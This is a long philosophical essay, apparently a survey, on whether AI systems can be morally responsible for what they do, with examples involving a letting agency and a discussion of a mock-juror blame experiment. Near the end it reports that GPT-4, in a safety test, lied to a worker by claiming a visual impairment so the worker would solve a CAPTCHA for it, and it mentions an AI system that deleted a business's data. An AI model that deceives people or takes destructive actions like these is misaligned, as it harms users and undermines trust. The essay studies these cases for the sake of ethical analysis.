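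Schmitz and Bryson therefore reject the premise that a machine's ability to adjust is enough for our practices to work, because they think those practices need agents who are permanently sensitive to penalties. They would also reject Gogoshin's step 4, since a robot that followed every rule but was indifferent to penalties would not meet their standard. Floridi and Sanders propose modifying or deleting badly behaved programs, but Schmitz and Bryson see little more value in calling this an attribution of responsibility than in describing swatting a fly that way.

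This is a strong argument about whom to put in charge. If anyone could remove Ruth's fear of disgrace with an injection, the agency would be unwise to trust her with deposits. But the injection wouldn't show that she wasn't responsible for the false entry she made beforehand. Similarly, knowing that someone could later wipe the program's memory doesn't settle whether it was responsible when it changed the ledger.

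Engineers might also build a system whose motives nobody could alter. Schmitz and Bryson reply that it would still be unsuitable for government, partly because machines can operate on a far larger scale than people. They also think good administration depends on officials having varied moral outlooks, which AI systems would not reproduce. These are good reasons not to appoint such a system, but they don't show that it couldn't be responsible.

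### Whether a language model can commit itself to anything

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that the right behaviour, or the right response to blame, could ever be enough to make a system responsible. Keshet argues that a responsible agent must have commitments, which require the ability to regard an act as its own and stand by it or disown it. Someone who deliberately deceives a friend commits herself to a course of action, unlike someone who hurts a friend during an epileptic seizure. Keshet adds that commitments require thoughts that mean something to the agent itself. A thermometer that shows 22°C has no such thoughts, and its display is about the temperature only because people read it that way.

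A language model takes the text so far and calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The system then picks one, often partly at random, and repeats the process, so the same question can produce different answers. Keshet argues that this variation isn't choice, because randomness doesn't make the model the author of an answer and the model doesn't endorse any of the alternatives. Keshet extends this argument to models that write out their reasoning or compare several answers, because they generate that text in the same way. A model may write that people ought to keep their promises and later defend breaking them, without treating either statement as binding.

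Keshet can accept Gogoshin's point that people observe only behaviour and still reject step 1, that our practices set the standard for responsible agency. Keshet thinks treating a system as if it had beliefs may help us predict it, but doesn't make those beliefs meaningful to the system. This also rules out the functional view. Even if a program processed the tenant's complaint perfectly and changed how it works, Keshet would still deny that it regarded the false entry as its own.

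Responsibility plausibly requires commitment, but it is harder to show that language models have no commitments. A complete description of the activity in Ruth's brain wouldn't mention commitments either, so describing how a model produces text doesn't prove that it lacks them. Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. It covers learning to predict text written by people, but developers now commonly train models further on their own answers, rewarding some and penalising others. This doesn't give a model commitments, but it means the model's behaviour reflects more than patterns in human writing.

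The example about promises is weaker still. People contradict themselves too, and a current model shown both of its statements will usually try to reconcile them. Keshet could reply that this is only more pattern-matching. But if no behaviour could count as evidence that a model has a commitment, the argument depends entirely on prior views about what computation can do. Keshet relies partly on the philosopher John Searle, who argued that manipulating symbols by rules isn't enough for understanding. Searle's argument would apply to any computer program, although Keshet draws the conclusion only for systems that work roughly as language models do.

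### Responsibility as something we assign

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) think it is a mistake to look for the property that makes a machine responsible. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, they regard personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that communities give to things for practical reasons and can split up. A country could make an AI system liable to sanctions without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

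Leibo and colleagues take as their model maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused. The law treats the ship as a defendant because its owner may be abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then does harm, there may be no human to hold responsible, but a court could seize the agent's funds or suspend its software.

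Leibo and colleagues suggest requiring such agents to hold registered capital or insurance. Under Roman law, owners similarly gave a fund to slaves who did business for them, and this fund also capped the owner's liability. Because an agent might copy itself and get new credentials to escape a penalty, they also discuss registering agents and giving them lasting identities. This partly answers Schmitz and Bryson, because institutions might make sanctions harder to escape. But a register would not stop someone from changing what an agent responds to.

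Leibo and colleagues hope that sanctions will correct agents as well as deter them, but they don't require an agent to learn from a sanction. Taking a faulty agent out of service may be enough. They think a community decides whether to assign responsibility, and should do so where it solves a problem. They reject the assumption, shared by Gogoshin, List and Keshet, that a machine either meets or fails some standard for responsibility.

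Leibo and colleagues treat all responsibility as something people assign, much as the teacher in David Miller's example makes Johnny responsible for clearing up the classroom. This works well for compensation, since a court can sell a ship to pay it without thinking the ship is guilty. It works less well for blame, because the teacher's deciding that it would be convenient to blame Johnny doesn't make it true that he made the mess.

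On this view, whether to hold the program responsible for the tenant's lost deposit depends largely on whether he can pursue anyone else. The letting agency still exists and can repay him, so there would be little reason to hold the program responsible, even if it fully understood that it was cheating him.

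## Whether the functional view makes responsibility too cheap

If communities simply assign responsibility, as Leibo and colleagues think, then nothing about the letting agency's program can settle whether it is responsible. On the functional view, the program's own abilities do settle this, because a responsible system must be able to take in blame and adjust. But many things change for the better when someone punishes or corrects them, and hardly anyone thinks that most of them are responsible for what they do.

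Campbell illustrated this objection to Schlick with a dog that runs off with its master's lunch. Punishment may well keep the dog from doing it again. If being responsible means having motives that punishment can improve, Schlick should hold the dog responsible.

Campbell's explanation of why we don't hold the dog responsible is more doubtful. He said we suppose that the dog "couldn't help it", because its act was just a link in a chain of causes, while we usually believe that human acts are not. But someone who thinks determinism applies to both people and dogs will still treat Ruth differently from the dog, presumably because Ruth knew that the money was the tenant's. So the example counts against the influence theory even if Campbell was wrong about free will.

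More examples are easy to find. Saying a firm "no" each time a one-year-old hits someone will probably teach the child to hit less. A delivery robot that loses points whenever it blocks a wheelchair ramp will learn to park elsewhere. Even a thermostat heats a room less after someone turns it down, though Fleig-Goldstein (2026) points out in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* that we repair a faulty thermostat and don't condemn it.

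Making responsibility a matter of degree doesn't help if the degree depends on how easily blame changes the agent. Jefferson saw that children would then be more responsible than adults, and some machines might be more responsible than children. Fleig-Goldstein recalls that GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, would often agree that 3 + 3 was 7 if a user insisted, and would apologise for having said 6. Its successor, GPT-4, kept answering 6. GPT-3 was easier to influence, but this was a defect.

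Blame can be mistaken. If a tenant accuses Ruth of losing a deposit he never paid, she will correct him. An agent that accepts every accusation is very easy to influence, but it doesn't understand what accusations are for.

### What it takes to understand blame

The main defence of the functional view is that the dog fails its test, because a system has to process the notion of responsibility and not just a smack or a lost point. This helps only if "process" means something fairly demanding. A company could write a short program that searches customers' emails for "your fault" and sends an apology and a voucher to anyone who uses the phrase. If the program also switched couriers after enough of these emails, it would in a sense be adjusting to being held responsible, without understanding anything.

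We can divide what is missing into five abilities:

1. The system can represent a norm, a standard that an act can meet or break.
2. It can attribute the act to itself.
3. It can understand the blame as being for that act, and not just as something unpleasant that has happened.
4. It can change because it understands this, and not only because the blame was unpleasant.
5. It can carry the change over to new cases where the same reason applies, even if they look different.

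Ruth has all five. She knows that a ledger should record what tenants paid, remembers that she altered this one, and realises that the tenant is angry about the alteration, not his rent. If this leads her to stop, she will also see that she shouldn't cover up a mistake in the cleaner's wages, though nobody has complained to her about wages.

The table shows which of these abilities each of six cases has. Colin belongs in the same row as Ruth because he can do what she can, even though he ignores complaints. The program that learns from reward is a simple one, like the delivery robot.

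| | Represents a norm | Attributes the act to itself | Understands the blame as being for that act | Changes because it understands | Carries the change to new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No | No |
| Dog | Uncertain | Uncertain | Probably not | Probably not | Uncertain |
| Program that learns from reward | No | No | No | No | Only if they resemble the old ones |
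| Language model after a rebuke in conversation | Yes, judging by its answers | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain | Often in the same conversation; uncertain afterwards |
| Six-year-old | Yes | Yes | Yes, for simple wrongs | Uncertain | Partly |
| Adult | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Many owners would rate the dog higher because they think it looks guilty when it has done wrong. Fleig-Goldstein cites research by Horowitz showing that dogs look guilty when they expect a scolding, whether or not they have done anything. A dog that looks guilty about chops it never touched makes much the same mistake as GPT-3 made about 3 + 3. The look is therefore poor evidence that the dog connects the scolding with its own act, though it doesn't prove that the dog fails to make the connection.

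The delivery robot has something a little like the ability to attribute an act to itself, because its training procedure works out which recent moves it should make less often after a penalty. But the procedure doesn't need the robot to have any record that it got in someone's way. The robot may afterwards avoid everything that looks like a ramp, including an unused loading bay, and still park across a fire exit.

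Language models are the hardest case. A current model can state a norm and apply it to a new situation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) still counts various failures of current models as evidence against robust moral competence, and notes that one model can answer from several incompatible moral outlooks. Answering from several outlooks shows little by itself, since a barrister can argue either side of a case, but we usually assume that the barrister also has a view of her own.

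The model can see from the conversation record which messages it wrote, so in a thin sense it can attribute an act to itself. Keshet would require it to own the act as well. An apology also does not show that the model understood the complaint. Fleig-Goldstein describes image generators that were asked for a room without an elephant, drew one, apologised, and then drew another. Newer models handle such requests better but still make similar mistakes. Champagne, in *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility*, adds that a robot can act on one set of principles and cite another when asked to explain itself, because the parts that produce good explanations need not be the parts that produce its actions.

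People also explain their own conduct badly, so it may be more useful to test what a model does when the reason no longer applies. Suppose a tenant tells a model that it shouldn't have put his medical details in a letter to his landlord. If the model understood, it should leave another tenant's debts out of the next letter. It should also put the medical details back if the tenant wants them mentioned, perhaps because he needs a ground-floor flat. Current models can often do both within one conversation. In a new conversation, the rebuke usually has no effect unless the system saved a note of it or the developers used it in training.

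Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, cite research showing that children as young as three or four begin to resist adults' requests that they see as harmful or unfair. So a six-year-old can probably tell wrongdoing from mere disobedience. But if Jane stops kicking Jimmy, it may be hard to know whether she wants to avoid hurting him or to keep her half hour of computer games.

Requiring the five abilities rules out the dog and the thermostat. It also makes children less responsible than adults, because responsibility depends on how much of each ability an agent has, not on how much a scolding changes its behaviour. But the requirement of understanding now accounts for most of the exclusion. The dog would probably fail even if we required only that an agent understand the accusation, with no requirement that its behaviour change.

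A defender of the functional view could answer that change is good evidence of understanding. If Colin said for years that he saw why cheating tenants was wrong, but never acted on it, we might doubt that he saw it. This seems right, but it means that the ability to change is evidence that someone is responsible, not part of what makes him responsible.

Having the five abilities isn't enough to make someone blameworthy, either. Campbell imagined a sincere but muddled citizen who suffers greatly for what he takes to be his duty while endangering everyone else. He could have all five. We might penalise him to make him stop, which is all that Schlick meant by punishment, but most of us wouldn't think him wicked. This is consistent with the functional view if the view is only an account of who is a candidate for blame.

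### Two ways of avoiding the list

Fleig-Goldstein prefers a single test, partly because nobody can yet reliably tell what a machine believes from its inner workings. On this account, a responsible system must be committed to the relevant norms. A system is committed to a goal if it keeps doing as well as it can towards that goal when its limitations change, switching methods where necessary.

Commitment then comes in degrees. Suppose one vegan eats meat when she is starving and also when refusing would be rude, while another eats it only when she is starving. The second is more committed, because she gives way in fewer situations and the first gives way in all of those too. If one gave way only when starving and the other only when refusing would be rude, the test wouldn't rank them. The test measures what an agent can withstand, so it doesn't favour agents like GPT-3 that anyone can sway.

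On its own, though, the test is also easy to pass. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a system can be committed to winning at chess. A heating controller might similarly count as committed to keeping a room at 20°C if it changed its method whenever someone opened a window or a sensor failed. So commitment has much to do with moral blame only if the norm is a moral one and the commitment is strong enough.

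On the functional view, whether an agent is responsible depends largely on whether it could overcome the limitation that made it fail. Fleig-Goldstein suggests that someone who knowingly does something extremely vile may be unable to improve enough, and classes agents who cannot improve enough as not morally accountable. This would excuse some of the worst wrongdoers because they are so bad, which is hard to accept.

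*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) avoids the list in a different way. Like Leibo and colleagues, it treats moral standing as something people confer, so a system's abilities are secondary. Champagne's objection resembles the point about Johnny and the messy classroom. If a billion people blamed an innocent traveller for not revealing where a secret briefcase was, the traveller still wouldn't know. Similarly, blaming a robot can't give it knowledge or intentions that it lacks.

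### Whether the system must mind being blamed

A machine might have all five abilities and not mind being blamed in the least. Many people would feel that there is then nobody there to blame. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, defended a demanding version of this thought. He imagined a weapon that chooses its own targets and commits a war crime. If it really made the choice, he argued, we can't fairly hold the officer who sent it responsible, or its programmers unless they were negligent. That leaves the weapon itself, and Sparrow's argument against holding it responsible runs roughly as follows:

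1. To be morally responsible is to be an appropriate target of blame or praise, and therefore of punishment or reward.
2. So a machine can be responsible only if we could punish it.
3. Nothing we do to a machine is punishment unless the machine suffers.
4. The suffering must matter morally, so that we would owe the machine something if it turned out to be innocent.
5. No machine in the foreseeable future will suffer in this way.
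6. So no such machine will be responsible for what it does.

Sparrow allows that we could dock a robot's wages, lock it up, give it electric shocks or destroy it. But he argues that a grieving relative would not be satisfied to hear that the robot had friction in its gears or couldn't play chess online. He also notes that a robot weapon able to suffer in the right way would defeat its own purpose, because armies want such weapons to keep soldiers from dying, and we would have to mourn these weapons as we mourn soldiers. Champagne agrees with Sparrow about suffering, and says that a responsible agent needs "skin in the game", which robots don't have.

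The step from blame to punishment is doubtful. A tenant can blame Ruth without wanting her punished, and people blame the dead, whom nobody can punish. Suppose that before altering the ledger, Ruth had taken a pill that blocked all painful feelings. She would still have known that she was cheating the tenant, and it would be odd for her to escape responsibility because she had arranged not to feel bad about it. Sparrow could reply that she is still the kind of being that can suffer, but that capacity would have played no part in what she did.

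Requiring suffering also doesn't exclude the dog, which suffers when its master beats it. Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers suggests requiring understanding instead. Children can suffer, but he thinks they are not appropriate objects of punishment because they can't fully understand the moral side of what they do, or how the punishment relates to the crime.

Perhaps what matters is guilt, and not suffering in general. Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, asked whether a company could have it. They began by listing what guilt involves in people:

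- believing that one is to blame, and attending to that fact
- feeling sadness, regret or anger at oneself
- being ready to apologise, accept harsh treatment and compensate the victim
- being disposed to change
- doing these things because one is responsible, not mainly as a strategy

On their account, guilt is useful to a moral agent because it provides a motive that doesn't depend on fear of outside penalties. It may also keep the agent's attention on what matters morally when other concerns compete. They argue that a company could have something that serves the same functions, which they call the "moral equivalent" of guilt.

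Björnsson and Hess imagine a chemical manufacturer, Acme, which a competitor accuses of polluting a river. Acme's own investigation suggests that the accusation may be true, and the board votes to accept that Acme is responsible. Acme then reprimands the managers involved, hires a consultant, gives money to environmental causes and starts an expensive cleanup. Its staff gradually become more careful. Björnsson and Hess point out that all this could happen even if every employee privately thought the accusation was false, so the guilt would belong to Acme and not to its employees.

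Acme presumably feels nothing, and Björnsson and Hess don't think it needs to. They say that if resentment demands pain, the disruption a company faces in having to change its values and habits can take the place of pain, since the company tries to avoid it. Someone who accepts Rosen's view of resentment will find this a poor substitute for suffering. But that person would say the same about Ruth after her pill, and would hardly conclude that she wasn't responsible.

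The argument assumes that companies have states that function as beliefs and desires. Björnsson and Hess concede that some readers may take their conclusion as a reason to reject functional accounts of moral agency. The argument is also easier to accept for Acme than for a machine, because Acme can draw on its employees' understanding of pollution and blame.

Still, we can look for the items on their list in a machine. A language model that apologises because people preferred answers with apologies during training need not be using each apology as a strategy. Björnsson and Hess note that human beings may have evolved to take responsibility because it helped them, yet a person can apologise simply because she sees that she was at fault. The image generator that drew a second elephant fails for the simpler reason that its apology led to no correction.

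Chai and Railton go further and leave out guilt. They observe that the law already holds companies to account without supposing that a company has moral emotions or a unified mind. A company only has to pursue goals, cooperate, follow or break norms, and respond to benefits and harms, and they think we could regulate AI agents in much the same way. These conditions are a sensible basis for fines and licences, but as an account of blame they would bring back Campbell's objection, because a well-trained sheepdog comes close to meeting them.

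The absence of guilt may still matter to the victim. Gogoshin concedes that robots can't feel the sting of condemnation, and that someone who blames one may be unable to forgive it if its remorse seems to be only a performance. But she points out that victims often get no better satisfaction from people, including some who struggle with addiction or mental disorder, and suggests that institutions could help both sides in such cases. A victim can have good reason to want a wrongdoer to feel guilt even if guilt isn't a condition of responsibility.

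### Whether it must understand moral reasons as such

The list of five abilities allows any norm. A program might know that the agency forbids false entries, recognise that it made one, understand that the complaint is about that entry, and correct itself wherever the rule applies. It could do all this without any idea that cheating a tenant is wrong apart from the agency's rule. Champagne endorses the remark that an obedient child isn't responsible, at least until she starts to use her own judgement, and that a well-trained animal never will be.

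Moral understanding need not involve feeling. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that an entity without consciousness could act, have moral concepts and moral understanding, and respond to moral reasons, and could therefore be responsible. If that is right, a machine could meet the requirement of moral understanding while failing Sparrow's.

Gogoshin thinks reliable good behaviour is enough, and replies that a higher standard would exclude many current members of the moral community. Learning to act for moral reasons depends on upbringing, education and other advantages that not everyone has. Gogoshin suspects that many adults whom we hold responsible aren't especially responsive to moral reasons, and that society keeps them in line with penalties and rewards.

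This reply fails because the requirement concerns what people can understand, not whether they usually act for moral reasons. A shopkeeper may give the right change for thirty years out of habit and fear of losing customers. He still has the understanding he needs if he can see that short-changing a confused old man would wrong the man, even if he seldom thinks about it.

A higher standard's effect also depends on how much it demands. If people had to justify their moral beliefs as a philosopher would, Gogoshin would be right, and most people would fail, including Harland's Fred, who can't explain why racism is wrong. But we can ask for much less. It may be enough for someone to see that a tenant's need for his money counts against altering the ledger, whatever the agency's rules say. Nearly all adults can do that, and many six-year-olds can do it in simple cases.

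A few adults may be unable to do even this. If we exempted them from blame, they would still belong to the moral community in some sense, since nobody blames babies and everyone thinks we owe them care. But exemption can also disadvantage them. Fleig-Goldstein remarks that a driver who pleads incompetence may escape a speeding fine but lose her licence. So we should be slow to decide that an adult can't understand moral reasons, and a poor upbringing or a long record of selfishness isn't enough evidence.

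## Whether the functional view confuses responsibility with control

An adult who can't understand moral reasons may still respond to threats, as a dog does. Other people can then control what he does without thinking him responsible for it. Critics say the functional view overlooks this difference between control and responsibility. They object that anyone who blames an agent in order to improve it is only managing it. They also object, mostly in the case of machines, that if engineers can change a program whenever it misbehaves, perhaps the engineers are responsible for what it does rather than the program.

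### Blaming someone and managing them

In Strawson's terms, managing or training a person means taking the objective attitude towards them. Campbell similarly objected to Schlick, finding it hard to believe that anybody really thinks responsibility matters only as a means of controlling future conduct.

Suppose Campbell's sincere but muddled citizen believes that chlorine is poisoning the town's children, and every month he breaks into the waterworks to turn it off, though he has already lost his job for it. The town may fine him or lock him up to make him stop, yet Campbell thinks we might even find such a man commendable. A vandal who turns off the chlorine for fun might stop after the same fine. The town manages both men in the same way, but we blame only the vandal, because of his motive.

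An influence theorist can accept this by making the motive part of blame, as Klampfer does. But then the expected improvement doesn't distinguish the vandal from the citizen, since the fine would improve them equally.

Jefferson replies that blame, unlike dog training, aims at moral understanding. Jefferson agrees with Strawson that the objective attitude may be appropriate towards somebody who can't understand moral demands. We can still threaten such a person with penalties, but we no longer expect them to admit that they did wrong.

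But some management aims at moral understanding too. A prison tutor who runs a course on how burglary affects its victims wants her students to understand what they did, yet she may not blame any of them. Jefferson can answer that people who blame are usually thinking about the past act. In that case, only someone who steps back to assess the whole practice of blame takes the objective attitude, and Strawson sometimes allows that attitude.

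The complaint applies more clearly to the companies that develop software. Suppose the letting agency's supplier collects tenants' angry messages and uses them to retrain the program. The tenants may be blaming the program, but the supplier treats their anger as information about what to fix.

### Blaming one person to improve others

Someone who blames for the sake of good effects may also end up using one person to improve another. Reproaching lorry driver B did more harm than it prevented unless other drivers were watching. Suppose ten are watching, and each becomes one percentage point less likely to do something that would cause 100 units of harm. That prevents an expected 10 units of harm, which turns a net loss of 3 into a net gain of 7.

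Suppose driver C did check his brakes, but the other drivers think he didn't. Reproaching C in public also costs 5. It saves the same 10 by changing the onlookers' conduct but nothing by changing C's, so the net gain is 5. The manager would do better to reproach B if she knew he was guilty. But if she can't find out who skipped the check, blaming C gains 5 more than blaming nobody.

The usual reply is that the truth may come out. If there is a 10% chance of this and the drivers' loss of trust would do 100 units of harm, the expected harm rises by another 10, and blaming C makes things worse by 5. However, with a hundred onlookers instead of ten, the benefit among them rises to 100, and blaming C makes things better by 85. C is as innocent as before, so it is hard to believe that whether the manager may blame him depends on the number of onlookers.

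Supporters of Milam's two-part theory needn't say that C is responsible for a missed check. But they still have to say that the manager should blame C if the benefits are large enough. They can fairly add that a real manager would seldom have good reason to be sure the benefits are that large.

Vargas judges the practice as a whole, and a practice that let managers blame innocent drivers would probably teach drivers that following the rules is pointless. He concedes that any justification of a whole system will allow some bad cases if the benefits are large enough. But his theory covers only responsibility and is compatible with other moral principles, so someone who accepts it can also hold that fairness forbids blaming C.

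Jefferson is more worried about agents who aren't responsible at all. Smart's schoolmaster might punish Tommy, whom no threat can influence, so that the rest of the class works harder. Jefferson sets out four options:

1. Accept that blaming Tommy is justified if others benefit enough.
2. Stop counting the benefits to other people.
3. Insist that only responsible agents are fit to be blamed, whatever the benefits to others.
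4. Show that blaming people who aren't responsible doesn't improve anyone's moral agency.

Jefferson holds that the benefits of blame to others are secondary, and that they can't outweigh a person's right not to be blamed when they aren't blameworthy. One objection is that this right has no place in a theory based on effects. Jefferson replies, much as Vargas does, that a person can assess blame by its effects without assessing everything that way.

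In support of the fourth option, Jefferson describes severely autistic teenagers who can't speak and attack their families under stress. Their families may need to restrain them, but treating them as fully blameworthy would teach nobody anything about morality, and would show a lack of compassion and a poor grasp of what moral agency requires. Jefferson admits that whether such blame ever helps is an empirical question, that psychopaths are a harder case, and that these replies don't fully resolve the problem.

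The fourth option doesn't help C. The onlookers know what to expect from a driver and are wrong only about whether C met that standard, so blaming him could still teach them a good lesson. C therefore needs a right not to be blamed, which he has because he checked his brakes. A theory can include such a right, but the good effects of blame don't explain it.

Someone might object that the manager uses B too, since reproaching him is worthwhile only because others are watching. Defenders of deterrent punishment can answer that B has benefited from the practice, because he has driven for years among colleagues who check their brakes partly because the firm reprimands those who don't. C has also benefited, but unlike B he followed the rules.

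If blame doesn't harm a machine, as Altehenger and Menges think, then using a program as a warning to others isn't unfair to the program, though it may still be unfair to people if it leads them to blame the wrong party.

### Giving reasons and retraining

Ruth's tenant tries to change her by telling her what she did wrong, and she can dispute it. An injection that made her honest would work equally well if she had never taken any money. A rough test for distinguishing the two methods is therefore whether they would work if the accusation were false. Giving reasons should usually fail in that case, because the result depends on whether she finds the reasons good.

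By this test, a tenant who complains to a language model gives it a reason, provided that the model would resist a false complaint. An engineer who edits the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, is more like someone giving an injection. Retraining is usually closer to an injection too, because penalising an answer makes similar answers less likely whether or not the answer deserved it.

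But there are many cases in between. The letting agency could save the complaint as a note that the program reads before each task. Developers can also have a model criticise and revise its own drafts using written principles, then train it on the revisions. The model's judgement then affects what it learns, although the developers chose the principles and could have used bad ones.

The line between changing for reasons and changing by other means isn't sharp for people, either. A reproach may work more through its tone than its content. A man who has thought hard about what his temper does to his children may take a drug to control it, so he changes by chemical means but for a reason.

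A defender of the functional view can distinguish a responsible machine from one that is merely easy to correct by asking who assesses a complaint. If the supplier's staff read a complaint about a program, decide that it is fair and retrain the program, the staff have responded to a reason. The program hasn't processed the blame, so it doesn't pass the functional test on that occasion, however much its behaviour improves.

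Even if a program assesses complaints for itself, the supplier could still edit it. But an unused power to change someone doesn't make their acts yours. Ruth would be no less responsible if a doctor had the injection ready but didn't use it. The engineers' past influence is harder to dismiss, because they gave the program its aims.

### Whether designing an agent manipulates it

In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) argue that a robot's history prevents it from being responsible. They draw on Alfred Mele's view that a person's autonomy depends partly on how they acquired their values. They argue that even a robot with every other capacity that moral agency requires would lack the necessary autonomy, because engineers made it what it is.

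In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) compares designing a machine with covertly manipulating a person, and distinguishes limiting what someone can do from controlling how they choose. Suppose a blackmailer secretly arranges things so that Colin's only options are to ruin his tenant's reputation or empty his tenant's bank account. Colin may still be responsible if he does one of these because he wants to. But if the blackmailer has tampered with Colin's mind so that he can't form any other intention, Colin isn't responsible. Courtenage argues that design affects a machine in this second way, because it supplies the beliefs and desires from which the machine chooses.

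Companies have founders and designers too, but Courtenage thinks they can be responsible because their members bring in values from outside the design. A board can decide to care about pollution and rewrite the company's policies. A machine that rewrites its own code can judge the changes only by standards that come from the original design. Making some of its choices random doesn't change this, since the designers put the randomness there.

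Manipulation directly challenges the functional view because it may not show in how an agent functions. If someone hypnotised Ruth the night before, so that she woke up wanting to cheat her tenant, she could still understand his complaint and change. She would pass the functional test, yet most people would excuse her. A defender of the view can say that Ruth is still a responsible agent in general and has an excuse for this one act. But if designing a machine counts as manipulating it, the machine has an excuse for everything it does.

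The comparison with hypnosis has a weakness, because hypnosis overrides values Ruth already had, and we can say what she would have done without it. A machine had no values before its designers gave it some. In this respect it is more like a child, who doesn't choose her first values either. Suppose Ruth's parents were swindlers who brought her up to think it was acceptable to cheat tenants. Many people would make some allowance for this, but few would say she could never be responsible for cheating anyone.

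The usual answer is that parents have much less control than engineers. They can't specify a child's desires, other people influence her too, and she may come to reject what they taught her. These differences are real, but they are differences of degree. If a dictator's scientists could fix a child's adult character as precisely as engineers set a thermostat, we might well excuse her. The case for excusing a machine would be weaker if it had learned its values from many conflicting sources and could criticise what its makers taught it.

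Courtenage accepts something like this. If engineers gave a robot only the general goal of making people happy by being happy itself, and left it to learn how, their influence might be weak enough for the robot to be responsible. Courtenage doesn't say how weak it must be. Language models are hard to classify. They learn from a vast range of human writing, which no designer composed. But their developers then train them towards a particular character and can test thousands of responses along the way, which is more control than most parents have.

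Developers' control is also imperfect. Hakli and Mäkelä note that programmers are often surprised by what their programs do after learning. But the programmers' surprise doesn't show that the program has control. If the hypnotist had made a mistake and Ruth had cheated the wrong tenant, neither would have controlled which tenant lost his money.

### Whether anyone is in control

If nobody controls what a machine does, there may be nobody responsible for the harm it causes. Andreas Matthias described this "responsibility gap" in 2004 and thought that traditional ways of assigning responsibility fail for such machines. Hakli and Mäkelä add that considering the designers, owners and users together doesn't help, because the group may lack the necessary knowledge and control just as each member does. They also reject the proposal that a person and a robot could form a joint agent in which the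 robot carries part of the responsibility. They argue that a robot can't be partly responsible if it can't be a moral agent.

Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, argues that human control persists. One starting point is a test of GPT-4 by the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation. The model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs, so it asked a freelance worker to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model falsely claimed to have a visual impairment. The testers had prompted it to reason about what to do but hadn't told it to lie.

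Calderonio then imagines a car factory that runs by itself once someone presses a start button. One day a part is missing, so the robots redesign the car to do without it, and the result differs from anything the operator expected. Calderonio denies that the robots decided to do this, because they were only carrying out a program that already allowed them to adapt. The factory couldn't do anything until someone pressed the button. Unlike children, who eventually act without their parents, an AI system always needs someone to activate it and give it a task.

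Calderonio applies this to Sparrow's officer, whose autonomous weapon kills the wrong person. The officer chose to activate the weapon and could foresee that it might make mistakes, so we can blame him.

Activation alone seems too weak a basis for this conclusion. A patient under anaesthetic can't do anything until the anaesthetist brings her round, but the anaesthetist isn't responsible if she goes home and hits her brother. Or suppose the letting agency's program runs whenever an email arrives, and the tenant's email asking for his deposit prompts it to alter the ledger. He started the process that cheated him, but nobody would hold him responsible. Calderonio could reply that the start button also stands for setting the system's purpose, and the agency set that purpose.

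What the officer could foresee is a better basis for holding him responsible. If he knew that the weapon selected a wrong target once in every hundred missions, he is responsible for taking that risk, like someone who lets a vicious dog off its lead in a park. He didn't choose the victim, and if the risk was small and the mission important, he may have been right to take it. In that case, no one may have done wrong, though someone should still compensate for the harm. This narrows the responsibility gap but doesn't show that someone is to blame for every harm.

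Even if the officer is to blame, the weapon could be too. A careless company and its program might both be fully responsible, like the poisoner and the gunman who killed the same man.

### Whether blaming a machine protects its makers

In practice, though, people may treat blame as a fixed amount to be divided. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people assign it in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, an experiment in which 199 people in the United States acted as mock jurors. Each judged two of four accidents involving generative AI. In one, an AI system deleted a business's data from a shared server after the manager had ignored advice to keep backups.

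The participants first learned a simplified legal idea of fault, based on whether someone had taken reasonable care and could have foreseen the harm. They then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the person who used it and the system itself. Of the 190 participants who passed a check on the facts in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some fault at least once. How strongly participants believed that AI systems in daily life could plan or feel was at most weakly related to how much they blamed the system.

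In the second phase, participants learned that the AI system wasn't a legal person and couldn't bear any fault, and then divided the fault again. The table shows the new answers of three people who had begun with identical ones.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another participant | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
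| A third participant | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Someone who thinks a company should answer for its machine will approve of the 55%. By that standard, some of the machine's fault went to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the machine (73%). But that count includes judgements by participants who only scaled up the other three shares in proportion, like the one who gave the company 47%. The victim or the user ended up with noticeably more than a proportional share in 26 of 95 judgements (27%).

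The lower figure is the better measure of whether people moved blame away from the company, and it suggests that most didn't. The experiment also can't show how much the company gained from sharing the blame with the machine, because every participant began with the option of blaming the machine. A comparison group that never had this option would have helped. One participant reasoned in the opposite direction: "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

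The third phase is relevant to the influence theory because it gave some participants a practical reason to change their findings. They learned legal rules with a threshold, so a small change in the percentages could decide how much a victim recovered or whether one defendant had to pay another's share. A calculator showed them the sums. Only 10 of 258 judgements crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who learned rules without one. A few of those who crossed it gave a new argument about the facts and didn't mention the money. The sums concerned compensation, not anyone's future conduct, but most participants seem to have treated fault as something to find out rather than adjust for its effects.

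The law can stop a company from escaping liability by blaming its AI system, whatever jurors think. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues point out that employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, and that courts could add an AI system's share of the fault to its deployer's in the same way. Finding the program at fault would then help the tenant claim against the letting agency. The European Union will instead apply strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of negligence, to AI products released from 9 December 2026.

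Without such rules, companies may have reasons to keep responsibility unclear. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) combines published research with interviews of 27 AI professionals to find the conditions under which nobody can be held to account for what an AI system does. It discusses earlier work on "accountability sinks", systems structured so that nobody has to answer for a decision. An organisation can encourage this by presenting its AI as objective and independent of human influence.

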